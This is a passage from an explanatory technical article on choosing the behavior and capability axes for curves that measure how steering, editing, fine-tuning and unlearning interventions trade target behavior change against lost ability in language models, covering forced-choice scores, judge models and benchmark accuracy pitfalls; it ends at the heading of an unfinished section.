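# Choosing the Axes of Behavior–Capability Curves for Language Model Interventions

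## What a behavior–capability curve shows

A behavior–capability curve is a graph of how much ability a language model loses when its behavior is changed. Developers and researchers often want to change one thing about a model they have already trained. They may want it to refuse dangerous requests, stop flattering its users, give the name of a new prime minister, or forget what it learned about a private person. Any deliberate change of this kind is an *intervention*, and interventions tend to have side effects. Making a model more polite, for example, can make it worse at arithmetic. One axis of the graph measures the change the researchers wanted, the other measures the ability the model lost, and the curve shows how both change as the intervention gets stronger.

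### Where an intervention acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. For each token in the text, the model carries a long list of numbers through a stack of layers. These numbers are its internal activations, and researchers call the running list the residual stream. The last step turns the activations into one raw score per vocabulary token, the *logit* z, and the softmax formula converts logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A much larger set of numbers, the weights, determines which activations a text produces. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

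Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a method in which a researcher collects texts that show the target behavior and texts that do not, averages the model's activations at one layer over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a vector v. During use, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α is the steering strength. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value pushes the behavior the other way.

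Editing rewrites a few chosen weights, usually to replace a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) represents a fact as a triplet, such as Rome, "is located in", Italy. The editor wants new weights that encode the revised triplet, hold up under rephrasing and change nothing else that the model knows. The last condition is the hard one, and the arithmetic of a basic method, ROME, makes it clear why. As Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, set it out, ROME treats one weight matrix W as a memory: a key vector k that stands for a subject goes in, and a value Wk that carries the associated fact comes out. To make the key k₁ return a new value v₁, ROME adds to W the matrix

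Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁).

The edited matrix W + Δ maps k₁ exactly to v₁. But it also shifts the output for another subject with key k by (v₁ − Wk₁) times k₁ᵀk / k₁ᵀk₁, which is zero only if k is perpendicular to k₁. Outputs for subjects with similar keys therefore shift by similar amounts. Each further edit adds another such shift, so the number of edits measures the intervention's strength.

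Fine-tuning resumes training on a new set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, whereas LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, confines the update to small low-rank matrices. According to *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA also preserves more of the model's existing knowledge. The strength of fine-tuning is the number of training steps or the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. Unlearning is the goal of removing some knowledge (the forget set) while keeping the rest (the retain set), and developers pursue it through fine-tuning or editing. Many comparisons also include prompting, where the developer writes the desired behavior into the instructions.

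### The curve, the frontier and dominance

The variable d is the strength of an intervention, in whatever unit that intervention uses. B(d) is the behavior change at that strength and C(d) is the capability loss, both measured against the original model, so both are zero when d is zero. Each strength gives one point, (B(d), C(d)), and joining the points in order of strength gives the curve.

Capability can mean many things, but researchers often measure it with the same few tests. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, usually scored by the share a model answers correctly. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles on which researchers measure how well a model predicts each next token. They usually report this as perplexity, which rises as the model gives the actual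 tokens less probability.

Theory roughly predicts the curve's shape for steering. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α grows, while the average prediction error (the cross-entropy, or logarithm of perplexity) grows with α² near zero. For small strengths, B is roughly proportional to α, so the increase in error is roughly proportional to B². Half the behavior change then causes about a quarter of the increase in error, and the first small step causes almost none. At larger α, the S-shaped curve flattens and extra strength changes behavior little. Their experiments on eleven language models showed the predicted error curve near zero every time, and the S-shape in most cases. In some of the exceptions, strong steering made the models output stray punctuation.

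That result concerns prediction error on the kind of text a model trained on, where a well-trained model has little room to improve and any intervention is likely to increase the error. Benchmark scores may behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak steering sometimes raised scores it was not supposed to affect.

A curve can also bend back, with a stronger intervention reducing both the target behavior and capability. AlphaEdit refines ROME-style editing by confining each update to directions chosen to leave a sample of known facts unchanged. When Suresh and Hariharan applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the model rated the new fact as more likely than the old one in 99 percent of cases after 2,000 edits, but in only 69 percent after 10,000. By then its MMLU score, on a 0-to-1 scale, had fallen from about 0.6 to near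 0.1. If behavior is measured by the share of edits that took hold, the 2,000-edit model is better on both axes.

The 2,000-edit setting *dominates* the other. One setting dominates another when it gives at least as much behavior change for no more capability loss, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The *frontier*, which many papers call the Pareto frontier, is the set of settings that no other setting dominates. Any setting with more behavior change than a frontier setting also loses more capability. One method dominates another when, for every setting of the second, some setting of the first dominates it. If the two methods' frontiers cross, neither method dominates the other.

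Often no single method is best on both axes. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) compares three unlearning methods, GD, KL and NPO, on Llama 3.1 8B at one setting each. KL lowered the forget-set score by only 2.0 points and left the retain-set score statistically unchanged. GD lowered the forget-set score by 6.3 points and the retain-set score by 1.5, and NPO lowered them by 22.9 and 15.8. The methods that forgot more also lost more on the retain set, so all three are on the frontier of this small group. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) places every unlearning method on a frontier, which is too generous because a method can forget less than a rival and also lose more on the retain set.

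A method can also be on the frontier and still perform poorly. In tests on GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) found that a method called GRU leaked the least of the supposedly deleted information, 38 percent, so no other method dominated it. But its perplexity on the text it should have kept was 79, while a rival that leaked 47 percent had a perplexity of about 3. The paper therefore also applies a ceiling of 10 to that perplexity, so that a collapsed model does not count as successful forgetting.

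### What people use the curves for

The most practical use of a behavior–capability curve is choosing a setting. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers a 7-billion-parameter model at the strength that gives the most control over its behavior while keeping at least 80 percent of its original capability score. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) limits the capability loss to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and picks the strength with the largest behavior gain within that limit. Raj calls this best point for a given limit the "frontier". Raising the limit gradually from zero would trace out the frontier as defined above.

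Comparing methods at only one point each can be badly misleading. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reproduced the finding, accepted by many researchers, that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when they gave each method the single learning rate at which it learned the new task best. When they ran both methods over a range of learning rates, the ranking reversed. For every LoRA checkpoint on GPT-2, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule for updating weights) as the model's original training. The ranking was the same on the larger Llama 2 7B. Lowering the learning rate was enough to make full fine-tuning forget less.

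Work on steering has had the same problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues found that steering at strengths of plus and minus one lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, while large strengths degraded the quality of free text. Either result alone would describe the method poorly. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe losses with a commercial steering tool but tested only its default strength, and the paper recommends a full sweep because a weaker setting might have been usable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a behavior score at one strength does not show the trade-off between behavior and capability.

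Full sweeps now exist for many methods. Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 methods on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and scored damage as the average of eleven measures. In their comparison, any steering method that got more of a target concept into the text than a well-written prompt also did more damage.

People also draw these curves to find out how much a behavior can change before the model's knowledge changes too. This matters particularly to safety researchers, because a graph of harmful answers alone would not distinguish a model that has learned to refuse from one that writes gibberish. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, so it is a weak guide to how much behavior can change in the largest commercial systems before knowledge does.

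### Two measures, two winners

So far we have treated C(d) as a single number, but there is no one obvious way to measure what a model has lost. The invented figures below describe two methods, X and Y, each at three strengths chosen so that the behavior changes match.

| Method and strength | Behavior change (points) | MMLU loss (points) | GSM8K loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, weak | 10 | 0.2 | 3 |
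| X, medium | 20 | 0.5 | 8 |
| X, strong | 30 | 1.2 | 15 |
| Y, weak | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Y, medium | 20 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Y, strong | 30 | 5.0 | 4 |

When capability is measured with MMLU, X dominates Y because it loses fewer points at every level of behavior change. The ranking reverses with GSM8K. A developer who will accept a loss of up to 3 points would use X at its strongest setting if they measured capability with MMLU, but only at its weakest if they used GSM8K. A change of units could not have reversed the ranking, because rescaling a measure preserves the order of its scores.

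Averaging the two tests does not settle the matter either, because the ranking depends on the weights. If the tests count equally, Y is ahead at every strength, and at the strongest setting it loses 4.5 points while X loses 8.1. But if every question counts equally and there are ten MMLU questions for each GSM8K question, X is ahead at every strength, with a loss of about 2.5 points at the strongest setting compared with 4.9 for Y.

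Real models produce disagreements of this kind. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports how prompting for a target concept changed scores on shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K. On a 2-billion-parameter model, MMLU accuracy fell only from 54.0 to 53.7 percent, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 79 percent to an average of 61 percent (with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points across cases). On a 9-billion-parameter model, MMLU accuracy fell more, by about 12 points compared with 4 for GSM8K. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods also depended on which side effect they measured, and that the measures generally agreed less on the smaller of their two models.

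Each of these tests samples only part of what a model can do. Damage confined to a few topics or one kind of reasoning may be obvious on one test but barely change the average score on another. Before using a curve to rank two interventions, researchers therefore have to choose its axes and know which losses the chosen measure would miss.

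## Measuring how far the behavior has moved

Researchers know which behavior they set out to change, but a behavior such as flattery has no natural unit. They can offer the model a fixed set of answers and measure which it is most likely to choose, or they can let it write freely and score the text. Sometimes one method shows the behavior increasing while the other shows it decreasing.

### Forced-choice scores

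In a forced-choice test, each question comes with one answer that shows the behavior and one that does not. A test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) might state a user's opinion and offer "(A) I agree" and "(B) I disagree". The model does not have to write anything. Raj takes the logits z⁺ and z⁻ of the two answers at the point where the answer would begin, and applies the softmax formula to those two alone:

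π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻)).

The average of π over all questions is the behavior score, and B(d) is the change in that average.

Other researchers use the logit difference, m = z⁺ − z⁻, which is the log-odds of preferring the behavior's answer. For answers longer than one token, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, replace each logit with the answer's average log-probability per token. For an answer y with tokens t₁ to t_K, following a prompt x, this is

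s(y) = (1/K) Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), so that m = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻).

The coarsest option is to count the share of questions on which m is positive, meaning that the model prefers the behavior's answer.

With single-token answers, π and m carry the same information about any one question, because π = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). They differ as measures of change. The slope of π with respect to m is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 50 percent and only 0.0475 when it is 95 percent. Adding 1 to the logit difference has these effects:

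| Probability before | Logit difference before | Probability after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 12.5% | +7.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 98.1% | +3.1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.6% | +0.6 |

Adding 1 to the logit difference raises the probability more than seven times as much from 50 percent as from 95 percent, so methods can rank differently on the two scales. Suppose a test has two questions, one starting at 50 percent and one at 95. Method P adds 1 to the logit difference on the first question only, and method Q adds 2 on the second only. Q has the larger average logit shift (1.0 against 0.5), but P has the larger average probability gain (about 12 points against 2).

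Counting preferred answers discards still more information, because a question changes the count only when m crosses zero. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a steering vector meant to keep models factually accurate when a user asserts something false. On 1,024 new questions, the vector raised Qwen3-14B's average logit difference by 0.37, but they found no reliable change in how often the model preferred the right answer.

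### Scores for free text

The simplest score for free text is the rate r = k/n, where k of n responses show the behavior. Its standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), or about 10 percentage points for 24 responses and a rate near one half, so small tests cannot detect small changes along a curve. A person or an automated scorer also has to decide which responses show the behavior. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models as they wrote summaries and scored the sentiment with both a word list and a trained classifier. The two methods gave similar results on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

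For behaviors that a word list can't measure, researchers often use a judge, a second language model that grades each response against a written rubric. The behavior score is then the average grade. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 grade 50 behaviors from 0 to 100. They calculated each grade by combining the probabilities the judge gave to the possible numbers, rather than using the number it wrote. They discarded a grade if those probabilities summed to less than 0.25.

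On a scale from 0 to 10, a response that ignores the chance to flatter and one that insults the user could both get a 0. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) therefore uses a scale from −5 to 5 for behaviors with a real opposite, such as accepting or resisting shutdown, and 0 to 5 for the rest.

### A model that repeats the target word

Suppose a researcher steers a model toward the subject of bridges so strongly that it answers every prompt with "bridge bridge bridge". These answers would get the top score on a metric that counts bridge words.

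Braun and colleagues' models approached this state in two stages. At strengths above about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article when the target was positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target in loops. The invented facts are the harder problem because a made-up happy event does make a summary more positive, so the sentiment score correctly rises, and only a separate check of the facts would catch the damage. With toxicity, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score moved only at strengths of 2 and above, where the text was already degrading, so someone looking only at the score might conclude that strong steering works.

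Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge can mistake an over-steered model's nonsense for hallucination, one of their target behaviors. They have the judge separately grade fluency from 0 to 2, and they keep a setting only if more than 28 of its 32 responses score at least 1. The exact cutoff probably matters little, because most settings produced either very few broken responses or mostly broken ones.

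The behavior score usually drops at extreme strengths. Braun and colleagues found that topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 and were lower at 5. Bas and Novak found the same rise and fall in trait scores, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. The behavior score is therefore most misleading at intermediate strengths, where the text is damaged but still strongly shows the target behavior.

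Forced choice can hide the fact that a model is broken, because π ignores every token except the two answers. If a broken model gives "A" a probability of 0.1 percent and "B" 0.01 percent, π is 91 percent, even though the model would print something else 99.9 percent of the time. Reporting the two answers' combined probability next to π would expose the problem with almost no extra work.

### The right letter without the matching action

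A model can also work well and still prefer the right answer for the wrong reason. Gao and colleagues built a steering vector from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed which letter stood for which label, keeping the vector fixed. If the vector carried the idea of "expected", its effect should have followed that label to its new letter. Averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the effect mostly stayed with the old letter. With the original lettering, the vector shifted the log-probability margin by 4.63. Under the five other letterings, the shift toward the old letters was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift toward the intended label ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. On a set of moral judgments about actions, however, the effect followed the meaning under all five.

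Letter preference is only part of the problem with forced-choice scores. Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector raised the forced-choice margin by 3.76 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.80 on the 7-billion-parameter model. In free text, at twice the strength, refusal scores on a 0-to-10 scale changed by +0.10 and −0.36, neither distinguishable from zero. Swapping the two letters barely changed the forced-choice effect, so a preference for one letter does not explain the gap. The sycophancy vector produced no gain in forced choice but raised free-text scores by an average of 1.11 points. A researcher who saw only the forced-choice scores would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector.

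Raj's open-ended audit covers more models. It takes settings chosen on forced-choice questions, within a limit on capability loss, for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 24 prompts per behavior under negative steering, no steering and positive steering. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses from 0 to 4 for the target behavior, without being told which model or condition had produced them. The average grades were:

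| Behavior | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy grades were in the expected order, but negative steering moved them about twice as far as positive steering did. Negative steering lowered refusal, but positive steering did not raise it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, perhaps because any disturbance makes a model less accurate.

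The vectors reliably changed which answer the models preferred, but that preference poorly predicted what the models wrote. Noise in the forced-choice scores is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Across all the selected settings, gains on the questions used for selection had a rank correlation of 0.945 with gains on new questions. The hallucination vectors also carried over to TruthfulQA, a different forced-choice test, where seven of eight combinations of model and direction moved the intended way.

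The audit also found that some responses did not finish within the token limit, a failure that no forced-choice test could reveal. Raj reran any response that hit the first length limit with a new limit of 4,096 tokens, and some still did not finish. All of these came from Llama 3.1 8B, on 7 of its 24 refusal prompts under negative steering and 5 of its 24 hallucination prompts under positive steering. To keep the comparisons paired, Raj dropped all three responses to each affected prompt, which removed 12 of the 288 sets. This rule is sensible for the behavior score, but it limits the grades to prompts on which every version of the model finished its response. Failing to finish on 29 percent of refusal prompts under negative steering is a loss of capability, and the capability axis should record it.

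A vector can also raise a behavior score by doing something cruder than intended. SteerCheck tests for this, in addition to comparing its vector with random ones of matched strength. Each of 64 facts appears once with a user who gets it wrong and once with a user who gets it right. A vector that promotes accuracy should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. Luo and colleagues first scored two models in two ways without having them write freely. The score with mistaken users rose in all four cases, but the score with correct users fell in every case except one Qwen3-14B score. That pattern looks more like a tendency to contradict users than a tendency to be accurate. When the models wrote freely and people graded the text, the models' results reversed. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed on both earlier scores, stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken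 users with no significant harm to correct ones, while Qwen gained less than 2 points.

### A behavior near its ceiling

A behavior that is already common in the original model has little room to increase. Hundia and colleagues raised the share of answers in which Llama 3.1 8B accepts correction or shutdown from 86 to 100 percent. On Gemma 2 9B, they raised the preference for small immediate rewards from 24 to 98 percent. The raw gains of 14 and 74 points make the Llama behavior look much harder to steer, but only because it started so close to 100 percent. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives 100 percent for Llama and 97 percent for Gemma.

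The same thing happens when the original model almost never shows the behavior. Braun and colleagues could not measure any reduction in toxicity, because the summaries contained almost none to begin with. A flat curve in such a case can't be used to judge the intervention. The best remedy is to choose prompts on which the original model shows the behavior about half the time.

The logit difference has no ceiling, so it can show changes that π and the rate compress. But it also keeps rising long after the change in behavior is too small to notice. Moving an answer from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds 2.3 to the logit difference, slightly more than moving it from 50 to 90 percent, yet it changes only about one sampled answer in a thousand. The probability is therefore the better measure of what users will encounter, while the logit difference is more useful for measuring how strongly an intervention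 pushes the model.

### Checking the judge

Free text avoids many of these problems, but the behavior axis is then only as good as the grader. Luo and colleagues required their judge, a Gemma model, to pass a test against human ratings before they would rely on it. The test used macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a judge cannot pass by getting only the common categories right. F1 for one category equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct uses of the category, FP wrong uses and FN misses. The judge scored a macro-F1 of 0.562, below the required 0.80. It scored zero on its worst category, which it never identified correctly. Three human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.985, where 1 is complete agreement. The judge failed even though the task was unusually easy for people, since the responses were limited to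 64 tokens and nearly all were coherent.

Gao and colleagues got much better results with a panel. The median grade from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.927 with human grades on 180 responses. But a curve plots differences between settings, so the panel needs to agree with humans on those differences, not just on individual responses. The panel and the humans agreed on the direction of the steering effect in 10 of 12 comparisons, so even a good panel may get the sign of a small effect wrong.

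A judge that always scores half a point too high does not affect B(d), because the error cancels when researchers subtract the original model's score. The error distorts B(d) if it changes with strength, as it does when the judge grades normal text accurately but broken text poorly. Researchers should therefore have people check the judge's scores on responses from every strength on the curve, including the strongest. Raj did not check the audit's single judge against people, so small differences, such as that between 2.62 and 2.51, deserve little weight.

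### Scores that include fluency

Given all the ways that broken text can fool a behavior score, it is tempting to build a penalty for broken text into the score itself. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a widely used steering benchmark, do this. A judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the target concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

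H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which falls to zero if any of the three does. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) still uses the same formula to rate steered text.

H is a poor choice for the behavior axis because it already contains part of the capability axis. A response with grades c = 1, i = 2 and f = 2 has a weak trace of the concept and is otherwise intact. A response with c = 2, i = 1 and f = 2 expresses the concept fully but only partly follows the instruction. Both have an H of 1.5, but they should be different points on a behavior–capability curve. If H is the vertical axis and capability loss the horizontal one, the same damage counts twice, and a fall in H might mean less of the behavior, worse text or both. The separate grades in AxBench show changes that H would hide. As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, instruction-following fell steadily for every method. The concept grade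 mostly kept rising when they steered at later layers, but rose and then fell at earlier ones.

Bas and Novak graded behavior and coherence separately. On personality traits, steering Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.8, slightly higher than the 87.9 for prompting. But across all behaviors, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A combined score would have shown that steering did worse, but not that it had produced the trait.

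H makes more sense when someone has to pick one setting. Maximizing the concept grade alone could select gibberish, and maximizing fluency alone would tend to select the original model. H rules out both because each would score zero on at least one component. For each concept, Wu and colleagues use H to choose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions, then report the score on the other half. This compares methods at their own best settings without inflating their scores through lucky choices of strength. However, the formula for H fixes the trade-off between behavior and quality, and a particular developer may weigh them differently. A developer who uses H to choose a strength should still report c, i and f separately at that strength, and plot the curve with c alone as the behavior.

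## Benchmark accuracy as the capability axis

Researchers most often measure capability loss as a fall in accuracy on a benchmark. They give the original model and the changed model the same n questions and record 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Accuracy A is the average of these marks, and the capability loss at strength d is

C(d) = A(0) − A(d).

MMLU is the usual benchmark. Its 14,042 test questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law, and each has four options, A to D. Accuracy is easy to compute and to compare across papers, but marking each answer only as right or wrong discards a lot of information.

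### When an answer changes

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is normally the option it gives the highest probability. Accuracy therefore has the same limitation as a count of preferred answers, because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If the right option's probability falls from 90 to 50 percent and the runner-up's rises to only 40, the answer is still scored as correct. But when the right option leads by only 31 percent to 30, moving one percentage point from it to the runner-up makes the answer wrong.

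*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured how far answers lie from that boundary using the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the best and second-best options. The paper studied compression, which reduces the memory or computation a model needs by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, and compression mostly changed the answers with small margins. If steering and editing behave similarly, a mild intervention will mostly change answers that the model was unsure of, and its knowledge of well-known facts can weaken considerably before the score changes.

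### The guessing floor

Random guessing gets about 25 percent of four-option questions right, so once a model's accuracy is near that level, further damage can't lower it much. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the effect of steering on accuracy as minimal and typically below 5 percent. But one of its six models scored 22.0 percent on MMLU before any steering, so that model's largest change of 0.0 points isn't evidence that steering was harmless. The model could answer some factual questions, since it scored 33.7 percent on TriviaQA, which has no answer options. In two of the other five models, steering changed MMLU accuracy by as much as 8.5 and 12.3 points.

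A score near the floor can also come from a model that always picks the same letter. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a small Qwen model until each weight in its main layers could take only three values. The compressed model scored 22.97 percent on MMLU and answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. To test whether it still held the knowledge, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a model's internal activations. The probe was right 43.76 percent of the time with the original model's activations and 26.68 percent with the compressed model's. Most of the knowledge was therefore probably gone too, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

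Malik and colleagues then scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its full text instead of its letter. The compressed model got 27.3 percent and the original got 27.0, even though the original had scored 44.7 percent by letter. The new method left the original model so close to chance that the benchmark could no longer show a loss from compression. Anyone who changes the scoring method should therefore check that the original model still scores well above chance.

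### The ceiling

The strongest models have the opposite problem, because their scores are close to the maximum. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 91.50 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which put it first in June 2026. According to the software vendor Atlan, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts leading models above 88 percent on plain MMLU. Atlan also gives an estimate that about 6.5 percent of the questions have errors in the answer key. If both secondhand figures are right, a model that answered every question correctly would score around 93.5 percent, and the leading models are within about six points of that.

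A ceiling mainly limits gains, but an easy test is also less sensitive to losses because the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the alternatives on most questions. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit compression method changed 8 to 16 percent of MMLU answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The same method changed only 3 to 6 percent on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. A leading model might therefore keep its MMLU score while getting worse at harder tasks. Most of the direct evidence comes from smaller open models, which usually score well below the ceiling, so MMLU may be a more sensitive test for them than for the largest commercial systems.

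### Knowledge or answer format

To score a point, a model has to know the answer and give it in a form that the scoring program recognizes. Steering can ruin the form completely. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares several steering methods on MMLU, mostly steering at the last token of the prompt. Steering at every token instead made the scores of the best competing methods collapse, because the models printed fragments of web addresses. We can learn almost nothing from such scores about which facts a model could still recall.

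Fine-tuning can cause a milder version of the problem. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after further training. When the answer options were numbers, some models trained on code gave the number instead of the option's letter. Others put their answers inside Python code. In these cases, the measured forgetting depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted an answer.

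The same uncertainty affects the largest steering losses in this literature. *Mind the Performance Gap* tests Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a written request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's activations. Sprejer and colleagues used 14 such requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and asked the models to reason in writing before answering. A judge model graded coherence from 1 to 5.

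| Condition | Llama 8B accuracy | Llama 8B coherence | Llama 70B accuracy | Llama 70B coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 64.1% | 4.6 | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 73.4% | 3.9 |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 52.9% | 2.5 | 79.0% | 4.4 |

The paper's headline figures, drops from 66 to 46 percent and from 87 to 73 percent, compare steering with prompting. C(d) requires a comparison with the models given no request, and by that measure the losses are still very large, at 17.8 and 12.1 points.

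The published results don't show whether the steered models lost knowledge or failed to format their answers correctly. The researchers counted any response without a valid answer tag as wrong, but they don't report what share of responses lacked one. They report that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherent text. If the steered 8B model had left out the tag in 28 percent of its responses and been as accurate as before steering in the rest, missing tags alone would explain its whole drop in accuracy. For the 70B model, 14 percent would be enough.

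Incoherent text probably causes much of the accuracy loss. Responses were right only 30 to 35 percent of the time when their coherence was near 1, but 70 to 90 percent when it was 5. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7 percent, but adding the same request to the prompt brought it back up to 50.9 percent. A request about style can't supply missing facts, so the steered model must still have been able to use some of what it knew. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses was only about 0.3, so there may be other causes.

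Fluent text does not guarantee that a model has kept its capability either. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) selected settings for high trait scores while aiming to keep at least 90 percent of normal coherence. On a set of tests that included MMLU, adding the same vector to every token still degraded capability more than two selective methods did. These changed only the tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a learned boundary.

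*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the format problem by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters without having the model write anything. This always produces an answer, but as with every forced-choice score, a model that would write nonsense can still do well. It is better to report both the letter score and the score on written responses, along with the share of written responses that contain no valid answer. If the written score drops sharply while the letter score stays about the same, answer format is the likely cause.

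### Gains that hide losses

Even when every answer is valid, C(d) is a net figure. Let F be the share of questions that a model got right before the intervention and wrong after it, and let G be the share it got wrong before and right after. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the marks for question i before and after,

F = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(1 − bᵢ) and G = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)bᵢ, so that C(d) = F − G.

Harmon and colleagues call F forgetting and G backward transfer. A model that loses 2 percent of its answers and gains 1 percent has the same C(d) as one that loses 12 percent and gains 11. The second has lost six times as many answers, and learning the name of one president does not make up for forgetting another. In their comparisons, teaching models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, highest in culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in math. An overall average would have offset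 the forgetting with the gains in math.

The same cancellation occurs between benchmarks. Yang and colleagues count an improved score as negative damage when they average their eleven measures, so a gain on one test can offset a loss on another. The gains they saw from weak steering disappeared or turned into losses when they reversed the vector's direction. Random disturbance should not depend on direction in this way, so the gains were probably real effects of the concept. Even if they were, a developer might care more about the losses than the gains.

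Some transitions happen by luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. With accuracy a before and b after, the share of questions it first got right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply this by the later error rate to estimate the lucky part of F, then subtract it:

F_chance = (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1) and F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0).

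The correction for G has the same value, so subtracting it from both doesn't affect the net change unless one of them reaches zero.

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent and no answers change from wrong to right, F is 10 points and F_chance is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 points. The paper's formula therefore gives 8 points of forgetting, although its text gives "about 6%" for this example.

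The formula can also remove too little. If an unchanged model has 80 percent accuracy and guesses afresh each time on the questions it doesn't know, it gets 6.7 percent of all questions right by luck on the first run. It misses three-quarters of those on the second, so F is 5 points. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points because it uses the error rate for all questions (20 percent) rather than the rate for guessed questions (75 percent). The remaining 3.7 points count as forgetting even though the model hasn't changed. If the model instead tends to repeat its guesses, as it may when a researcher scores letter probabilities, the formula could remove too much. A more direct check is to run the original model twice, with different random seeds if it writes its answers, and count the transitions between the two runs.

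The know-or-guess model is more useful for estimating how much a language model could forget. It implies that a language model with accuracy a on k-option questions knew a share (ka − 1)/(k − 1) of the answers, or none if that value is negative. With four options, the share is 73.3 percent for a language model that scores 80 percent and 2.7 percent for one that scores 27 percent.

### Answer flips

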